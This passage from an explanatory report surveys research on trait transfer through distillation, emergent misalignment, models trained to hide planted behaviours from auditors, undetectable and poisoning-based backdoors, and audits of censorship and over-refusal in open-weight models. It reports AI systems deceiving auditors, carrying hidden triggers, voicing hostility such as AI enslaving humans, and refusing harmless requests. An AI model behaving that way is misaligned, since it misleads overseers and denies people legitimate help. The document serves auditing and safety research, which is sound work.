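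In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used material closer to what companies train on. They made two versions of a Qwen model, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to meet a business goal. They had both versions answer the same science questions and kept only the questions that both answered correctly. They then trained other models on one version's answers, which had nothing to do with safety, and gave them new business dilemmas. A Granite model, which comes from a different developer, IBM, avoided harm 52 per cent of the time when trained on the more cautious version's answers, compared with 28 per cent when trained on the other version's.

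Much of the signal was in the roughly 2 per cent of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Excluding these tokens from training shrank the gap between the two Granite students by 59 per cent. Transfer was weaker with Mistral teachers, and the students' tendency to refuse harmful requests did not consistently follow their teachers'.

Censorship may transfer less easily than a general attitude because it appears only on certain subjects. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse almost every request that contained a hidden trigger. Student models trained on text that the teachers had written without the trigger refused about 1 per cent of triggered requests, roughly the same as before. Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token in ordinary text refused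 57.5 per cent on average and up to 85.5 per cent. These probabilities cover every possible next token, while a written answer shows only the tokens the teacher chose.

| Experiment | Relation of teacher and student | Training material | Trait | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGT | Different developers | Finance problems | Censorship about China | None detected |
| Tang and colleagues | From identical to unrelated | Number sequences | Preference for an animal | Strong if identical, usually weak otherwise |
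| Tang and Yen | Same or different developer | Correct answers to ordinary questions | Readiness to accept harm | Clear from Qwen teachers, weaker from Mistral |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Same family | Numbers and ordinary instructions | Refusal after a trigger | Almost none from text, up to 85.5 per cent from probabilities |

Several features of CTGT's experiment made transfer less likely. The two models were descended from different models, and finance problems would rarely trigger DeepSeek's censorship. The method Gorlla describes used probabilities, but only for about 100 tokens after each corrected mistake. CTGT plans to try a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student next, which would remove one of these obstacles.

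If the training material covers censored subjects, the student model can learn the censorship directly. In the experiment by Naseh and colleagues, ten stock replies about Taiwan were enough. A group that distils from DeepSeek therefore has more reason to worry about any examples concerning China than about DeepSeek's general influence. For a model that summarises an AI company's lobbying, the risky teacher would be that company's own model.

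### What later training leaves behind, and what it damages

When Tang and Yen gave students of the reckless teacher a final round of training, it did not fully remove what they had inherited. Training on preferences between pairs of answers made them more cautious, but they remained less cautious than students of the unmodified teacher given the same training. Training on examples of safe answers made them less likely to avoid harm in the business dilemmas.

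Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training on ordinary, harmless instructions made models more likely to help with dangerous requests. Albergotti argues that if people can easily remove censorship on purpose, they can easily remove other protections too. Ko found that the edit suppressing refusals in NVIDIA's model also made the model more likely to answer "yes" to statements on both sides of the Taiwan question.

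Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour far outside that task, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The effect also appeared in an open-weight Qwen model. It disappeared when the user in the examples asked for flawed code for a lesson, so the model had apparently learned something about intent as well as about code.

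There is no evidence that training on political summaries has such a dramatic effect. Still, if most of the 1,000 examples from the citizens' group describe hidden influence, the model may start finding it in whatever it reads. The group could check for this by giving the model letters from a hospital or a parish council.

### Who chooses the replacement values

Perplexity named its model R1 1776, after the year of American independence, which suggests that the company had its own view of political freedom. It reported that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers to the censored questions was one of its biggest challenges, but *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, in The Decoder, notes that it did not disclose its exact sources. Users of R1 1776 therefore exchanged one company's undisclosed choices for another's. Most readers outside China would probably prefer Perplexity's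 choices on Tiananmen Square, where the official Chinese account leaves out well-documented facts. A factual answer about Taiwan's legal status has to describe a dispute, and people disagree about how to describe it.

Ko shows that models' scores depend heavily on the wording of a test. When the statements called the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" instead of just "Taiwan", and gave the People's Republic its full name, every model's score rose by 0.10 to 0.33. Some existing scoring rules, including those of Ko's own earlier test, marked down the models closest to Taiwan's position, mostly because those models mentioned Beijing's claim in order to attribute or deny it. Ko proposes the constitution of the Republic of China as the common standard for factual questions. Beijing would reject that, and Ko acknowledges that people in Taiwan also disagree about what to call their state.

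The citizens' group would have the same problem on a smaller scale, because volunteers who suspect the company of improper influence would be writing the summaries that teach the model what influence looks like. They could ask someone who doubts their theory to write half of the examples, and include plenty of letters that contain only technical advice. If they also published the examples, readers could see which values the group had put in. Perplexity published its model's weights, but readers would need its 40,000 answers to see which values it had put in.

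Propagandists can also use fine-tuning to give a model the values they want. In an experiment, Waight and colleagues made Llama 2 more favourable to the Chinese government by training it on state news. The security company Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running its own modified, "uncensored" copies of Meta's Llama 3. Running its own copies meant the network no longer needed a Western provider that could close its account. CopyCop had apparently used OpenAI's models earlier, so open weights did not make the operation possible, but they made it harder to stop. Because the modified model would no longer refuse, the operators could put a political slant in their instructions without having to train it into the model.

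## What can independent auditors find in an open-weight model?

Auditors can look for a slant in a downloaded model by testing its answers, examining its internal activity while it produces them, or examining its training data. Each method requires different access.

| Audit | Hosted closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing answers | Anyone with an account, until the provider changes the model or closes the account | Anyone, on a copy that stays the same | Anyone, on a copy that stays the same |
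| Examining internal activity | Only people the developer admits | Anyone who can run the weights | Anyone who can run the weights |
| Examining training data | Only people the developer admits | Only people the developer admits, apart from passages the model has memorised | Anyone |

Of the audit methods, testing a model's answers takes the fewest resources. The citizens' group does this when it swaps one company's name for another's and compares the summaries. But auditors see only the behaviour their questions trigger. If a model misdescribes a company in one answer out of 1,000, auditors who ask 500 random questions have a 61 per cent chance of missing the problem (0.999 to the power of 500). With 3,000 questions the chance falls to 5 per cent, provided someone recognises the bad answer.

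As a model processes each token, it uses its fixed weights to compute numbers called activations, which change from one question to the next. If a particular pattern of activations appears whenever a model is about to recite an official position, auditors might notice it even if they hadn't thought of the right question to ask. Hosted services normally return text but not activations.

Training data can help explain where a slant came from. For example, Waight and colleagues counted how often state wording appeared in a public collection of training data, and Ai2's tool traces Olmo's answers to matching training documents. The other two audits can show that a model has a slant, but usually not whether its developer intended it.

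### Comparing two models from the inside

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) describes a way to look for differences between two models without deciding beforehand what they might be. The paper first compares the 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

They first gave both models the same text, half of it from web pages and half from chats, and recorded the activations in a middle layer of each. Llama and Qwen divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers had to match up corresponding stretches. This gave them 100 million pairs of activations.

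A single activation is a list of thousands of numbers that a reader can't interpret directly, so the researchers trained a separate network, called a crosscoder, to describe each pair as a combination of features. A feature is a recurring pattern that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a subject or a tone. The crosscoder could use only about 200 of its 131,072 features at a time, so it had to learn patterns that came up repeatedly.

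An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn features that both models have, because a shared feature helps to reconstruct two activations at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted the differences, so they divided the features into a shared set, a Llama-only set and a Qwen-only set. Apart from an auxiliary term, the training minimises this error:

error = ‖x_L − x̂_L‖² + ‖x_Q − x̂_Q‖²

Here x_L is Llama's activation, and x̂_L is the crosscoder's reconstruction of it from shared and Llama-only features. The second half of the formula does the same for Qwen with shared and Qwen-only features. Suppose the text is about the protests of 1989. Both models may have features for "Beijing" and "protest", which can go into the shared set. If Qwen's activation also contains a tendency to avoid the subject that Llama's lacks, the crosscoder needs a Qwen-only feature to reconstruct it.

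An AI model then labels each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. These labels are guesses, so the researchers test them by steering, which means changing a feature while the audited model is answering. They replace the activation h with h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If the answers change as expected from the label, the feature probably helps to cause the behaviour.

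### The national features

The researchers made a second comparison between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen3. The main findings from both were these:

| Feature | Model | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of weakening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen3-8B, and again in DeepSeek's model | Propaganda-like answers | More truthful answers, for example about Tiananmen Square |
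| American exceptionalism | Llama 3.1 8B | Assertions of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS-20B | Refusals of harmless requests, including a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich | Fewer refusals, but mostly invented text in place of the copyrighted work |

They also found narrower features in Qwen for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and accusations of "debt trap" diplomacy. The DeepSeek result is weaker confirmation than it looks because that model was built on Qwen3 and may have inherited the feature.

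To measure the effects, the researchers steered each main national feature on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. The Chinese feature moved Qwen's answers in both directions and had almost no effect when transferred to Llama. Strengthening the American feature made Llama's answers steadily more boastful about the United States, while Qwen's stayed at the lowest rating. When asked about other countries, the steered models still brought up the Communist Party or American superiority. Each feature therefore seems specific to one country rather than to propaganda in general.

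The Chinese feature is better evidence of a slant than the American one, because Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square without any steering, while Llama gave a balanced answer until the researchers strengthened its feature. A model can evidently contain a feature that would make it boastful without being noticeably boastful in ordinary use, so auditors who find one still have to test the model's unsteered answers.

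The copyright feature is the best evidence for the method, because the researchers had not known about that difference beforehand. Earlier work on censorship had led them to expect the political features.

The method isn't very reliable, however. Across five training runs of the crosscoder, with different settings or random starting points, the broad Chinese feature appeared every time, the American one four times and the narrower Chinese ones two or three times. Most features that the crosscoder assigned to a single model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so auditors have to sort through thousands of candidates. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend it only as a first screen. They also had trouble comparing a model with its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison an auditor would want to make for a Japanese model built on Qwen.

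If Llama and Qwen had the same slant, the crosscoder would probably put it in the shared set, which nobody examined. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) reduce this problem by comparing a new model with four others at once and examining what the features of those four cannot reconstruct. To test the method, they trained a Mistral and a Qwen model to promote odd causes, such as a fictional dessert brand. In all six cases, the feature for the planted cause ranked first.

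Wu and Che also found a group of features in Qwen 2.5 that nobody had planted, which frame politics in terms of public order, such as by justifying the suspension of news media during unrest. Steering these features changed how often the model used that framing. But Wu and Che stress that the finding is relative to their four reference models, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo, all from American or European developers.

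### Testing answers against known facts

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (March 2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues took the more direct approach of asking Chinese models about subjects those models were likely to censor. They generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They kept 100 on which Qwen3-32B gave especially inaccurate answers, and used 90 of these for the main test.

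To build a list of facts for grading each question, the researchers took more than 1,500 facts from repeated answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check them. Gemini then used the lists to score each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. Three large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, all scored below 30. The researchers had picked questions that drew falsehoods from a Qwen model, so these scores don't measure how honest the models are in general, or even about China.

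The models had learned more than their usual answers revealed. The researchers presented the questions in different ways and also fine-tuned two smaller Qwen models to be honest about unrelated subjects. Over ten answers to each question, the 8-billion-parameter model, the smaller of the two, got 26 per cent of the facts right before the honesty training and 73 per cent after it. The training examples contained none of these facts, so they must already have been in the model's weights. No method eliminated all the false answers.

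The Qwen models also judged whether their own answers were truthful nearly as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini did when the researchers presented those answers as another model's. Asking the models to confess directly worked less well. The larger model confessed too often, and the smaller one confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. The test left out answers on which the measures of honesty conflicted, which are probably the ones a reader would most want help with.

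The citizens' group could easily try this by pasting the summary and the original letter into a new conversation and asking what errors the summary contains. It should be more cautious about asking a model whether the model is biased. *Did you lie?* (2026) examined models trained to have hidden objectives and found that asking simple questions about those objectives was often too error-prone for a real audit. The Llama model in one test may not have been able to report its objective. The two findings are compatible, since a model can contain information about what happened in Tiananmen Square without containing any about its own training.

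Model size also limited this study. Casademunt and colleagues examined internal activity only in the two smaller Qwen models, which fit on one processor, and tested the three large models only through their answers. Few outsiders have machines that can run models that large and record their internal activity.

### Why an unknown slant is harder to find

The researchers who studied Chinese censorship knew which subjects to ask about, could assemble a list of facts, and had models without the same censorship for comparison. Auditors rarely have such help, and the citizens' group would have much less if it suspected that a model was too favorable to AI companies. "Lobbied against the clause" and "provided technical input" might both accurately describe the same letter, so the group couldn't detect the slant by checking the model's answers against a list of facts.

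Researchers can test auditors by planting a behaviour in a model and asking them to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to admit to them. Some of the models express scepticism towards regulating AI when the conversation turns to specific legislation, which is very close to what the citizens' group would worry about. Other hidden behaviours include subtle self-promotion and a quiet preference for Russia's interests.

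An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary chat and 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue.

Tools that examine internal activity helped less. In one group of models, ordinary chat uncovered the scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. A tool that lists the model's active features raised this to 8, and one that describes activations in words raised it to 14. Two tools that used only the model's output reached 15. On the models the researchers had trained hardest against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with the internal tools than with chat alone, partly because the tools' misleading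 output led it to follow false leads.

Most of what auditors can find may be in the model's answers, which helps groups without specialist skills. Having the weights is still useful, because the better tools for studying answers work by controlling the exact text that the model continues. Someone running the model can always do that, while a hosted service may not allow it.

A real slant is probably harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviour instilled by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than behaviour a model picks up more diffusely, such as an attitude absorbed from thousands of trade journals. Even for planted behaviours, the investigator's average success rate ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 per cent, depending on how the researchers had trained the models.

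Some failures may also come from the test itself, because a model may not clearly show the behaviour auditors are asked to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), a study from November, screened 13 AuditBench models against an ordinary Qwen model, and only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. To pass, a model had to show it on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than the ordinary model did.

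Auditors can also find things that aren't there. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor on an ordinary Llama model with nothing planted in it. Under two sets of instructions to the model, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no hidden behaviour only about half the time (49 and 53 per cent). Under a third set, which forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely reached that conclusion. Most of the false alarms were vague, harmless-sounding goals that could fit almost any model. The citizens' group already expects the company's model to be biased, so it should mix in summaries from an unrelated model and not tell the volunteers judging them which model wrote each one.

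A full understanding of how a model works would reduce the need for guessing, but the researchers best placed to achieve it have turned to more limited goals. Jack Lindsey writes in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. It has had more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change of direction a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

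Independent auditors can show that a model has a particular slant, but they can't rule out others. Anthropic's researchers have the weights, the training records and far more computing power than any outside group. If they can't list everything that affects a model's answers, an independent auditor can't either.

### Bias tests that throw away refusals

Auditors can also miss a bias in answers they have already collected. Many bias tests discard refusals before scoring because a response such as "I can't assist with that request" contains little to score. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) shows that discarding refusals can hide bias. The researchers asked three small open-weight models about people with and without mental health conditions, describing each person as either American or North Korean. One set of prompts included questions such as how the model would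 feel about renting a room to the person.

On those prompts, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On a second set, which asked what action to take, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. The other two models, Gemma 3 and Mistral, refused none. An auditor who excluded refusals would have missed this difference.

Putting the refusals back did not solve the problem. The researchers ran them through seven scoring tools: two word lists, a program trained to detect toxic comments, and four AI judges. Most of the tools that could tell answers apart scored a polite refusal as unbiased. On one word list, North Koreans originally got 2.16 times the bias score that Americans did. Including the refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, which made Llama's treatment of the group it refused more often look better. The other word list seemed to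 reflect the gap in refusals, but only because it split "I can't" into two parts and included the word "can".

A better judge wouldn't fix this, because each tool reads one response at a time and the disparity appears only when groups are compared. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model refuses each group, alongside the bias in the answers it completes. All the refusals came from one 8-billion-parameter model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to others, but the scoring flaw doesn't depend on the gap's size. Waight and colleagues, for instance, dropped every refused question when they retested newer models for a pro-China slant. If a model summarises allegations against a competitor but declines to summarise the same allegations against its own developer, the refusal is useful evidence for the citizens' group, but a volunteer tidying up failed summaries might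 delete it.

### Backdoors that auditors cannot detect

A developer could plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret signal. This can be much harder to find than a general slant. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm could then sell applicants tiny changes to their details, such as adding a few pounds to the amount requested, that guarantee approval.

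Their first construction can add a backdoor to any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier changes its output when an input contains a valid signature and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. An auditor who can only test inputs would have to forge a signature to find any difference between the two. This kind of backdoor might also survive some further training.

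That proof covers auditors who see only a model's outputs. The paper's second result is more worrying for people who rely on open weights, because the auditor has the complete model and its training data and still can't tell whether it has a backdoor. The person training the model follows the normal procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. This proof has three important conditions:

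- It covers two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. Large language models are far more complicated, and the paper does not prove the result for them.
- The auditor has limited computing power, in the sense that cryptographers use when they call a code secure.
- Certain mathematical problems, about lattices in one case and hidden patterns in networks of points in the other, are as hard as researchers believe.

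The theorem shows that a dishonest developer could plant a backdoor that an auditor might miss, even with access to the weights and the training data. It isn't evidence that any developer has done this, and it's a remote concern for a group summarising letters.

Auditors are in a better position if an outsider plants the backdoor by slipping mislabelled examples into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proved that such a backdoor can't have cryptographic protection. If a model can learn the secret signal from labelled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can train another model to learn it too. An attacker can't use this method to install a signal that is too hard to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

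Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which a defender would still have to obtain. The proof also doesn't cover someone who sets the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as a developer could. People who download a model are therefore better protected, at least in theory, against someone who poisoned the developer's data than against the developer.

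### How independent the auditors are

Many of the people auditing open-weight models work for or with companies that sell closed models. Jiralerspong was an Anthropic fellow and Bricken was an employee there, and they used Claude to rate their results. Several AuditBench researchers were also at Anthropic, and the team used Claude to investigate. Casademunt and colleagues used an OpenAI model as their source of facts and a Google model to produce their scores, and one of their co-authors works at Anthropic.

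None of this makes the findings wrong. Claude has no obvious reason to misjudge whether an answer repeats the Chinese government's position, and Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 of its similarity ratings by hand. Misjudgment would be a greater risk if the citizens' group used Claude to judge whether summaries were too friendly to Anthropic, because Claude could share the bias it was supposed to detect. When answers are graded against a fact list from GPT-4.1 mini, they also get no credit for facts that the model left out.

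Kashif and colleagues used only open-weight models as AI judges, and chose ones small enough to fit on ordinary computers. This avoided dependence on closed models but made the judging worse, as the two Gemma judges flagged most responses whether or not anything was wrong with them. A group could compromise by using a closed judge for most of the work, repeating a sample with an open-weight judge, and having volunteers read the cases where the two disagree.

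Publishing the materials does more to reduce readers' need to trust the auditors. Casademunt and colleagues released their questions, code and transcripts, and Sheshadri and colleagues released their altered models and investigator. A sceptic who thinks Anthropic's researchers were unfair to Qwen can download Qwen and repeat the work with a different judge. Readers mostly have to trust the auditor's account of what is inside a closed model.

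### Access that developers can grant or refuse

Since October 2026, some outsiders have had inside access to the leading closed developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require it to remove some sensitive information.

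OpenAI followed on November 16. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these arrangements.

| Auditors | People and time | What they can examine | Who can limit publication |
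|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Models, internal tools and safety practices | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their own safety training or controls, from training to internal use | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | On site for six weeks | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
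| Anyone with open weights | No limit | The published model | Nobody, apart from the courts |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of auditors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily.

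METR's first results from inside Anthropic show how much a developer can withhold even from readers of an independent report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, and Apollo secured a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which is much better than not knowing, but they can't check it.

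Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and too dependent on access that the company can withdraw to be a real check. The article quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but they can have friends who work there. METR's disclosure at least lets readers take these ties into account.

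Nobody can end an audit of open weights by withdrawing access, but the published model is only part of what an auditor might need to see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as the attack on Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release, or from weak monitoring of them. An auditor who has only the weights of Muse Spark Open would still need access to Meta to learn what its unreleased models are doing, how it supervises them or what happened during training.

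Negotiated access doesn't replace open weights for the citizens' group either. METR, Apollo and Transluce are investigating dangers such as sabotage and deception, not how a model describes its developer's lobbying. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A group with a downloaded model can at least make its tests repeatable by publishing the letters, the prompts, every answer (including refusals) and the exact version of the weights it used.
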